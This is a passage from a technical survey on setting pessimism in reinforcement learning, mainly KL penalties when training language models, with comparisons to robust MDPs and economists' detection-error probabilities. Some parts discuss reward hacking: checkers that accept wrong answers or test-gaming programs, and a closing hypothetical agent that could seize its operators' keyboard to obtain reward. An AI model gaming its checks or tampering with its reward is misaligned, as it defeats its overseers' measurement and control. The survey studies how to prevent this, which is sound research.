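The other argument against the penalty is that a model has to change a lot to learn long reasoning. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, calls the KL restriction unnecessary because a model can move far from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. DeepSeek's first version, trained only on rewards from rules, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while its answers grew much longer. DeepSeek applied the penalty in the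 training loss instead of the reward, because a penalty added up over every token may discourage long answers.

DeepSeek was more cautious with learned rewards. It used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's last training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore set the level of pessimism through the number of these steps rather than through $\beta$.

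### Published settings

Several later projects also dropped the penalty, including *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long answers, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) recommends varying the penalty's strength by domain.

| Report | KL penalty | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | $\beta=0.001$, with a new reference policy every 400 steps | To balance exploration and stability over thousands of steps |
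| *DAPO* | None | Long reasoning moves the model far from its start |
| *UloRL* | None | Follows DAPO |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by domain, weak or absent for some, such as mathematics | Can improve performance |
| *Aryabhata 2* | None | Two GPUs couldn't hold the reference model as well |

Ackermann and colleagues add that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also did without the penalty, while Kimi K2 kept it.

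Setting $\beta$ separately for each domain makes sense for DeepSeek-V3.2, because some of its training rewards are more reliable than others. Rules score the reasoning and agent tasks, while a reward model scores general tasks against a list of criteria for each prompt. But the section of the paper that recommends separate values gives neither the values nor an experiment comparing them.

DAPO's experiments don't isolate the penalty's effect either. They add techniques one at a time, raising the AIME score from 30% to 50%, but removing the KL penalty isn't one of the steps. *APO* (2025) does test removing it, on models that handle images as well as text. The model without the penalty was better at reasoning for most of training, but it later began to decline while the model with the penalty kept improving. The model with the penalty was also consistently better on general benchmarks. A designer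 who looks only at early results on the training task would therefore miss the penalty's benefits.

In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the KL penalty made GRPO's error rise during training when the reward came only at the end of an answer. The baseline's penalty ($\beta=0.04$) measured divergence from the policy that had just written the answers, not from a fixed starting model. This kind of penalty limits how far the policy moves while it learns from one batch, so the result provides little evidence about how far the policy should move in total.

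### Choosing among correct answers

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what $\beta$ does when the reward is 0 or 1. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of every accepted answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales. If the reference policy passes the check with probability $p_0$, the $\beta$ that gives a pass rate of $p_1$ satisfies

$$\frac1\beta=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}+\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

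A target pass rate of 90% requires $\beta=0.23$ if the reference policy passes 10% of the time, and $\beta=0.45$ if it passes half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the target pass rate and calculating $\beta$ from it, since the pass rate means the same thing for every model. At $\beta=0.001$, the penalty hardly limits the pass rate. The formula gives practically 100% even for a problem that the reference policy solves once in a million attempts.

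The KL penalty still affects which correct answers the policy gives. Suppose the reference policy gives three correct answers with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives the first answer earns the same reward as one that varies its correct answers. With any positive $\beta$, the varied policy can score higher on the penalized objective. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy's probabilities approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which are the reference policy's proportions among correct answers. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then 0.69 nats, compared with 2.3 for always giving the first answer. A small $\beta$ therefore acts as a tie-breaker that preserves variety, which matters when someone draws many attempts and keeps the best.

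The tie-breaker can fail if the model can't represent that ideal mixture. Dymetman's example uses three-token sequences built from three kinds of token, and a checker that accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The policy sees only the previous token, so it can't reliably match the first one unless it repeats itself. At $\beta=0.2$, the best policy it can learn puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At $\beta=0.1$, it puts 97% on just one of those three. The ideal mixture would give about 49% to the six correct sequences outside those three. Dymetman expects large language models to behave similarly but presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a proof.

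### Overfitting the training problems

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger $\beta$ could prevent a late decline in performance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using DAPO. Its validation score on the 2024 AIME problems peaked at 37% after 140 steps and then fell. They went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference policy, and resumed training with different penalties.

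Without a penalty, the score fell immediately. With $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved briefly and then fell. With $\beta=1.0$, it stayed stable but stopped improving. The researchers also tried penalizing divergence from the original model instead, and performance fell rapidly. They tried nothing between 0.1 and 1.0, so a useful value could lie in that range. Part of the decline may be the optimizer's curse, since they picked the starting checkpoint for its high validation score.

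The policy was overfitting its training problems, so training accuracy kept rising while validation accuracy fell. The reward wasn't faulty, since the checker applied the same rule in training and validation. Accuracy on a fixed set of problems is a proxy objective, even if the checker marks every answer correctly.

Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of small penalties to the direction of the KL divergence. The standard penalty uses *reverse KL*, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which averages over the policy's answers. *Forward KL*, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$, averages over the reference policy's answers. Suppose the reference policy uses two solution methods equally often, and training makes the policy favor one of them.

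| Policy's use of the two methods | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99.99% and 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

Reverse KL never exceeds 0.69 nats here, even if the policy abandons one method completely. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty for doing so is only 0.07 in reward, so a slight gain on the training problems can outweigh it. Forward KL grows without limit as a method disappears. In the experiment, raising $\beta$ reduced reverse KL sharply but forward KL much less. At $\beta=1.0$ the penalty suppressed helpful changes along with harmful ones.

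This explanation is incomplete, because the formula that GRPO uses to estimate the penalty complicates it. Let $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ be the probability ratio for a sampled token. The estimate is $\rho-\ln\rho-1$, and its gradient is $(1-\rho)\nabla\ln\pi$. Averaged over tokens drawn from the policy, this gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\bigl[(1-\rho)\nabla\ln\pi\bigr]=-\sum\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\nabla\ln\pi=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi),$$

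which is the gradient of forward KL at each position the policy reaches. Huang and colleagues used this estimate in their main sweep. They repeated the sweep with an estimate that has the gradient of reverse KL, and got the same pattern. So the direction alone can't account for the failure.

A more likely cause is that both estimates use only the policy's own answers. Once the policy rarely uses a method, few samples contain it, so the penalty has little chance to restore it. Those few samples can also destabilize training. If a token's probability has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, GRPO's estimate pushes it back up with a weight of 99. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a corrected estimate that reduces the weight to 4.6. The same $\beta$ can therefore have quite different effects depending on which estimate a training program uses.

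Huang and colleagues' remedy fits this explanation. They add a correct answer from the reference policy to every group, so the old methods keep appearing in training. Instead of using a KL penalty, they optimize a mixture of the two policies. The score rose from 37.1% to 43.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 15.2% to 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, which they didn't use to select checkpoints. Generating the extra answers increased the compute used for sampling by about 25%.

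### Resetting the reference policy

DeepSeek-R1's developers loosened the constraint over time by replacing the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. After each reset the divergence starts again from zero, so the policy can keep moving without an ever-growing penalty. If training reaches the best policy in each stage, the result after $i$ stages is

$$\pi_i(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{i\,\hat r(y)/\beta},$$

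where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original reference policy. This is the same as one stage with a coefficient of $\beta/i$. DeepSeek's first version trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 stages, so its coefficient of 0.001 would correspond to about 0.00004 without resets.

In practice, resets may do more than lower $\beta$. Ackermann and colleagues tested them on summarization, training on a learned proxy reward and judging the results with a gold reward model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%, and no fixed $\beta$ did as well. Lowering $\beta$ to $\beta/i$ at stage $i$ while keeping the original reference policy helped, but less than resets did. For the best of the four models they tested, resets made no real difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

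Designers who use resets must also choose how often to do them. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with their own method, resetting the reference policy every 80 to 160 steps worked better than never resetting it. With a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, resetting at every step gave fast early gains but instability later, so they stopped resetting after 180 steps. Frequent resets keep the policy close to its recent versions but don't limit how far it can drift from the original model.

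### Penalizing the gradient instead

Ackermann and colleagues think resets help because the reward's gradient shrinks late in each stage, as the policy settles into a flatter region. Their gradient penalty, which steers training away from sharp peaks of the proxy score, does this directly. Training maximizes

$$J-c\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward, the gradient is with respect to the model's parameters, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. At a sharp peak, similar answers get very different scores, and if true quality changes gradually between them, some of those scores are probably wrong.

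Calculating the penalty's gradient exactly would take a lot of computation, so the method estimates it. It computes the reward gradient, moves the parameters a very small distance along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference as the basis for the estimate. In one setup, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

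They compared it with a KL penalty on grade-school math, using two sizes of Qwen2.5. In one set of runs a rule checked the final answer, and in the other a small language model judged correctness given the true answer. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
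| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.05$ | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With a rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered accuracy, by a lot for the smaller model. With a judge's scores as the reward, dropping the penalty was disastrous for the larger model. These results support setting $\beta$ by the reliability of the reward, as DeepSeek-V3.2's recommendation implies. They are weaker evidence that a gradient penalty beats a well-chosen KL penalty, because the researchers didn't tune $\beta$ for these tasks. They didn't tune $c$ either, but they did try two learning rates with the gradient penalty. In an earlier test on general instructions, where they tuned both penalties, a 3-billion-parameter model won 59% of comparisons with the gradient penalty and 53% with the KL penalty.

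The gradient penalty also helped when the rule was accurate. On harder math problems, training without any penalty between steps 250 and 1,000 raised accuracy on the easiest fifth of the test problems from 87.0% to 87.9%, but lowered it on the hardest fifth from 15.2% to 14.3%. With the gradient penalty, accuracy improved on both groups. But the theory behind the penalty fits reasoning poorly, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a wrong answer can lie in a flat region, where a gradient penalty might encourage it.

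### Exploited checkers

Programs that check answers also make errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites test suites that accept programs written to pass only the visible tests, and checkers that reward a correct final answer reached by invalid reasoning. Findings differ on how much such errors affect training. Plesner and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that errors in up to 20% of the checks changed validation reward by no more than one point, while Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors could make training stall or collapse.

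In theory, the choice of $\beta$ doesn't affect how often an accepted answer is wrong, because the best policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer, right or wrong, by the same factor. Suppose the reference policy gives correct answers 30% of the time, wrong answers that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and rejected answers 60% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$ these become 62%, 21% and 17%. As $\beta$ approaches zero they approach 75%, 25% and 0%. A quarter of the accepted answers are wrong at every $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ also raises true accuracy, as long as the checker never rejects a correct answer. With a reward model, true quality can fall as $\beta$ shrinks.

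Actual training differs from this because one model learns all the problems together. Li and colleagues trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that also accepted one particular wrong answer to each. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. When it was the same for all 64 problems, the share rose to an average of 16.0%, though it fell in half of the ten runs. Tripling the learning rate made the share rise in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

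The number of checker errors was the same in both cases. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one problem, the model is rewarded for it there but penalized for it on the other 63. If the checker accepts the answer on every problem, the model is always rewarded for it and learns to use it generally. The experiment is far smaller than real language-model training, but it suggests that a checker's error rate is a poor guide to how much protection a policy needs. Two corrections to the checker that removed the same number of errors led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart. Li and colleagues recommend looking first for wrong answers that the checker accepts and the model already gives to many different problems.

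## What the cases share and where they differ

The earlier cases use different numbers to guard against different errors, but much of their mathematics is the same. Training with a KL penalty gives the same policy as optimizing for the worst reward function in a certain set, just as solving a robust Markov decision process means optimizing for the worst transition model in a set. However, designers can calculate $\psi$ from the amount of data they have, while the set of reward functions depends only on the reference policy and $\beta$.

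### The KL penalty as an adversary

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then changes the rewards. Write $\Delta(a)$ for the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of action $a$, with a negative amount meaning a raise. In each state, the changes must satisfy

$$\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}\;\le\;1 .$$

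Lowering one reward uses up part of this limit, so the adversary has to raise others. To find the most harmful change, define $w(a)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}$. Then $\Delta(a)=\beta\ln\frac{w(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$, and the policy's average loss is

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta(a)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{w(a)} .$$

Since the $w(a)$ add up to at most 1, the last sum is zero when $w=\pi$ and positive otherwise. The worst change is therefore $\Delta(a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$, and the average loss equals the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective also maximizes the worst-case reward.

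Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. The table gives the best policy and the adversary's response when the reference policy picks each action half the time.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the first action | Cut in its reward | Raise for the second action | Reward of both afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50.7% | 0.149 | 0.151 | 0.951 |
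| 1 | 57.4% | 0.139 | 0.161 | 0.961 |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 0.064 | 0.236 | 1.036 |

The adversary makes the two actions equally good, so the policy gains nothing by changing its mixture. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* that, for a wide range of penalties, the penalized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. This is a weak property in the two-action example, because every policy is optimal when both actions earn the same reward. The more useful result is a guarantee that, for every reward function in the set, the policy's average reward is at least the value of its penalized objective.

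The pattern also holds over many steps. In a grid world where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward the pill and raises it for moving toward the water.

### How large an error the penalty covers

If the reference policy gives a group of answers a total probability of $q$, the constraint lets the adversary lower the group's reward by at most $\beta\ln(1/q)$. That is $4.6\beta$ for a group with a probability of 1% and $13.8\beta$ for one with a probability of one in a million. Using a KL penalty therefore amounts to assuming that a reward model's overestimates grow no faster than the logarithm of an answer's rarity.

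This gives another way to understand the heavy-tail results of Kwa and colleagues. With a power-law tail in which answers with errors above $t$ have probability $t^{-2}$, the largest cut is $2\beta\ln t$, which is far smaller than $t$ when $t$ is large. With an exponential tail of scale $s$, the largest cut is $\beta t/s$, which covers an error of $t$ if $\beta$ is at least $s$. The earlier calculation of when the best policy's score stays finite gave the same threshold.

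Conservative Q-Learning fits the same pattern but makes larger cuts. When $\mu=\pi$, its average cut over the policy's own actions is $\alpha$ times the χ² divergence from the data policy. For an action the policy takes 50 times as often as the data policy did, the cut is $49\alpha$, compared with $3.9\beta$ under a KL penalty.

### Why β has no confidence level

Nothing in the adversary's constraint depends on how many preference judgements the reward model learned from or where it makes mistakes.

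The set can also change when the policy doesn't. Many reinforcement-learning methods reward a policy for high entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability over many actions. The resulting objective differs only by a constant from one with a KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy, so the best policy is the same. But the constraint becomes $\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}\le1$, so the adversary can only raise rewards. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that even the original reward function is outside this set. Since the same policy can correspond to two very different sets, the set can't measure which errors are likely.

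A confidence statement requires knowledge of the errors. Let $X$ be the amount by which the proxy reward exceeds the true reward. A general inequality for KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\text{true reward}]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_\pi[\text{proxy reward}]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\ln\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\bigl[e^{X/\beta}\bigr].$$

If $X$ is normally distributed under the reference policy with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term is $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. The total deduction is then smallest at $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For $\sigma=1$ and a divergence of 2 nats, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the deduction is 2. This is the KL counterpart of the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues calculate from a correlation, and it has the same weakness. The designers must know the distribution of the errors,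 including its tail, and they can't learn it from a KL penalty.

### The matching penalty for transitions

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, show that designers can also replace uncertainty about transitions with a penalty. Suppose the transition probabilities in a state can differ from their estimates by any array of numbers whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares) is at most $\psi$. The worst case then lowers the value of that state's update by

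$$\psi\,\gamma\,\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\pi_s\rVert ,$$

where $v$ lists the values of the next states and $\pi_s$ the action probabilities in state $s$. The change in value is a sum of products between the errors and the numbers $v(s')\pi_s(a)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits such a sum to the product of the two lengths.

Suppose two next states have values of 3 and 4, so that $\lVert v\rVert=5$. At $\psi=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a policy that always takes the same action has a penalty of 0.45. A policy that chooses evenly between two actions has a penalty of 0.32, because the errors for both actions share one limit. If each action has its own limit, mixing does not reduce the penalty.

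This penalty depends on the values of the next states, whereas a KL penalty on the policy does not. Derman and colleagues conclude that penalties on the policy alone protect against errors in the reward but not in the transitions. A KL penalty would therefore give the wrong kind of protection to a hospital with an accurate reward and a poor model of how patients deteriorate.

The penalty is faster in practice. On a 5-by-5 grid, evaluating a fixed policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with ordinary robust optimization, and the results were the same. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to learning from experience and to continuous environments.

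But the simple formula makes the set too large, because it allows errors that stop the probabilities from adding up to 1. Excluding those errors in the example would cut the penalty for a single action from 0.45 to 0.06. The proof that the calculation converges also requires a small radius. For sets measured in L1 distance, $\psi$ must be below about $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, or 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99. In the earlier three-state example, getting a Hoeffding radius that small would take about 107,000 recorded transitions.

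### Detection-error probability

Macroeconomists choose the size of a KL-based set by a method that none of the earlier cases used. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (2003) studies a decision-maker who distrusts an estimated model of the economy. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent propose guarding only against alternative models that a statistician couldn't reliably tell from the estimate with the available data. If an easily detected alternative were true, the data would already have revealed it.

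In this method, a hypothetical statistician has $T$ observations and must decide whether they came from the estimated model or the worst-case one. The statistician picks the model that makes the observations more probable. The *detection-error probability* $p$ is the chance of picking the wrong one, averaged over the two possibilities. It is 0.5 when the models are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are easy to tell apart. Designers choose the lowest $p$ they will accept and enlarge the set until $p$ falls to that level.

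For example, suppose the estimated model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, higher outcomes are better, and the worst-case model has mean $-w$. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the data is

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(-w\,x_t-\frac{w^2}{2}\Bigr).$$

If the estimated model is true, $L$ has a mean of $-w^2T/2$ and a standard deviation of $w\sqrt T$. The statistician errs when $L$ is positive. The other kind of error is equally likely, so

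$$p=\Phi\Bigl(-\frac{w\sqrt T}{2}\Bigr),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on this method, gives the same formula. The KL divergence between the models is $w^2/2$ nats per observation, which serves as the radius $\psi$.

| Lowest accepted $p$ | Worst mean, 100 observations | Worst mean, 10,000 observations | Divergence over the whole sample (nats) |
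| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.005 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | −0.17 | −0.017 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.26 | −0.026 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | −0.33 | −0.033 | 5.4 |

The set shrinks as data accumulate, as it should. In this example, the method also reduces to a lower confidence bound. At a detection-error probability of $p=0.2$, it subtracts 1.68 standard errors from the mean, nearly the same as a one-sided 95% bound. At $p=0.05$ it subtracts 3.29, which leaves only a 0.05% chance that the true value lies below the bound. A designer who mistakes the detection-error probability for the chance that the truth lies outside the set will therefore be far too pessimistic.

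The method's main advantage is that $p$ keeps its meaning when the problem changes. QuantEcon compares two models of consumption growth, one in which shocks are permanent and one in which they fade. To reach the same $p$ in both, the adversary's penalty per nat must be a fifth as large in the second model as in the first. Economists who kept the penalty fixed would assume very different amounts of doubt in the two models without noticing. Designers who copy $\beta$ from one training setup to another have a similar problem.

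Someone still has to choose $p$. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015), a study of government debt, accepts values of 0.2 or more because an earlier study did. It also assumes 240 periods so that its results can be compared with other work, although its own calibration used 74. In the normal example, a worst-case model with $p=0.2$ after 240 observations has $p=0.32$ after 74, so the sample size chosen matters about as much as the threshold.

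Anderson and colleagues call their test deliberately oversimplified, because it compares only two models, treats them as equally likely beforehand and gives both errors the same weight. For complicated models, they use an upper bound on $p$ instead of calculating $p$ itself. In the normal example the bound is 0.35 when $p$ is actually 0.2, so designers who apply the threshold to the bound get a larger set than they intended.

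Versions of the method also differ in which models they test. Hansen and Sargent test the worst-case model for a particular decision. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) instead requires every model in the set to be hard to detect, whatever the decision. It uses robustness only for errors too small to detect and leaves larger ones to diagnostic checks and better modeling.

That division of labor fails where there are no data. Suppose one type of answer beat another in 60 of 100 comparisons. At $p=0.2$, the test keeps alternatives in which the first type's true win rate is as low as about 52%. The test can't rule out any win rate for a type of answer that appears in no comparison, so the set of alternatives has no limit. The economists largely avoid this problem because every quarter's data provide information about the same shocks. A language model in training can move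 toward answers that no one has judged, and there the method implies complete pessimism unless the designers add an assumption.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main uses of pessimism in the three settings.

| Case | What is uncertain | Unit of the number | How designers set it | What validates it | Too much looks like | Too little looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
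| Robust Markov decision process ($\psi$) | Transition probabilities | Distance between distributions | Sample size and accepted failure rate, or held-out results | Violation rate in a simulation | Bounds that never fail but promise little | Bounds that fail more often than promised |
| Lower confidence bound | Values of rarely recorded options | Standard errors | Accepted failure rate, though many theorems leave a constant open | Problems with known answers | Every estimate cut to zero | A winner with two lucky observations |
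| Conservative Q-Learning ($\alpha$) | Values of actions rare in the data | Units of reward | Trials in a simulator, or defaults from other tasks | Returns in the simulator | Imitation of the recorded behavior | Predicted values that explode |
| Offline policy selection | Which trained policy is best | Failure rate or quantile | Judgement about acceptable risk | A small real trial | A safe but mediocre choice | The most inflated estimate wins |
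| KL penalty with a reward model ($\beta$) | Whether the score reflects quality | Units of reward per nat | A sweep, or saved versions of one run | A judge not used in training | Quality still rising when training ends | The score rises while quality falls |
| χ² penalty | Size of the reward error | Standard deviations of the score | Formula based on a correlation | Judgements of the reference policy's answers | No policy has a positive guarantee | A rare disaster missing from the sample |
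| Disagreement among reward models ($\lambda$) | Scores on which the models differ | Inverse units of reward, for a variance penalty | A sweep against a gold model | Outside judgements of quality | One dissenting model rules out good answers | Answers on which the models disagree keep winning |
| KL penalty with a checker ($\beta$) | Whether success carries over to new problems | Units of reward per nat | Often near zero, by argument | New problems and audits of the checker | Accuracy stops improving | Validation accuracy falls while training accuracy rises |

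A setting's units determine whether designers can transfer it to another problem. A 5% failure rate means the same for a bus route and a hospital, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scale of the rewards.

Too little pessimism is also easier to notice than too much, because it often causes a visible failure, such as predictions in the trillions or a sudden fall in a judge's ratings. When there is too much, designers usually see a lack of improvement, which they would also see if the task offered nothing to gain.

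Every check in the table depends on information that the optimizer didn't use. Designers of language models can get more of it by paying for new judgements, while designers who have only a fixed dataset face the regress described earlier.

### The agent that defers to its mentor

Most of these methods fall back on a known behavior when pessimism is high, such as the data policy or the reference policy. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that falls back on a human mentor instead. At every step, the agent can act or let the mentor act.

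The agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and updates those probabilities as it observes. To evaluate plans, it takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches a chosen level. It values each plan at its lowest expected reward under any of those models and picks the plan with the highest value. It then estimates what the mentor would earn, using one world model and one model of the mentor drawn at random from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if that estimate exceeds the plan's value plus some positive random noise.

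Suppose the agent has three world models and one plan, and the mentor would earn 5 under every model.

| World model | Probability | Reward from the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.6 | 10 |
| Second | 0.3 | 8 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 |

At a level of 0.5, only the first model counts, so the plan is worth 10 and the agent acts. At 0.8, the second model counts too, the plan is worth 8, and the agent still acts. At 0.95, all three count and the plan is worth 1, so the agent defers unless the noise is at least 4. When it defers, it gives up a plan that has a 90% probability of being better than the mentor's.

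In exchange, Cohen and Hutter prove an unusually broad safety result, assuming the true environment is among the agent's models. Designers choose a limit on how much computation it takes to recognize an event, and a failure rate they accept. For every event within the limit, some level of pessimism ensures that the agent never takes an action that immediately causes the event unless the event has happened before. The probability that this guarantee fails is no higher than the accepted rate, and when it holds, only the mentor can cause the first occurrence. The designers don't have to define the bad outcomes, but more complex events require more pessimism.

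The agent also eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The mentor's actions supply new evidence, so wrong models lose probability and the agent can become more confident. Conservative Q-Learning, by contrast, keeps its penalty no matter how much data the designers have.

These results don't show how long that takes. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and Cohen expects it to be less likely to outperform a human. He says he doesn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raises the stronger worry that such an agent might always defer to its mentor. Although the agent provably stops asking for help eventually, it could still defer throughout any period that matters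 to its users.

Cohen thinks that much less pessimism may be enough to prevent some failures. Suppose an agent has two explanations for its rewards: they depend on whether its operators are satisfied, or they depend on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. If the second were true, the agent could get high rewards by seizing the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that also considers the first explanation gives this plan a low value, because seizing the keyboard would displease the operators. To avoid this failure, the agent only has to be pessimistic enough to include the first explanation. A guarantee against every unprecedented disaster within the limit may require including models so improbable that few of the agent's own plans remain acceptable.
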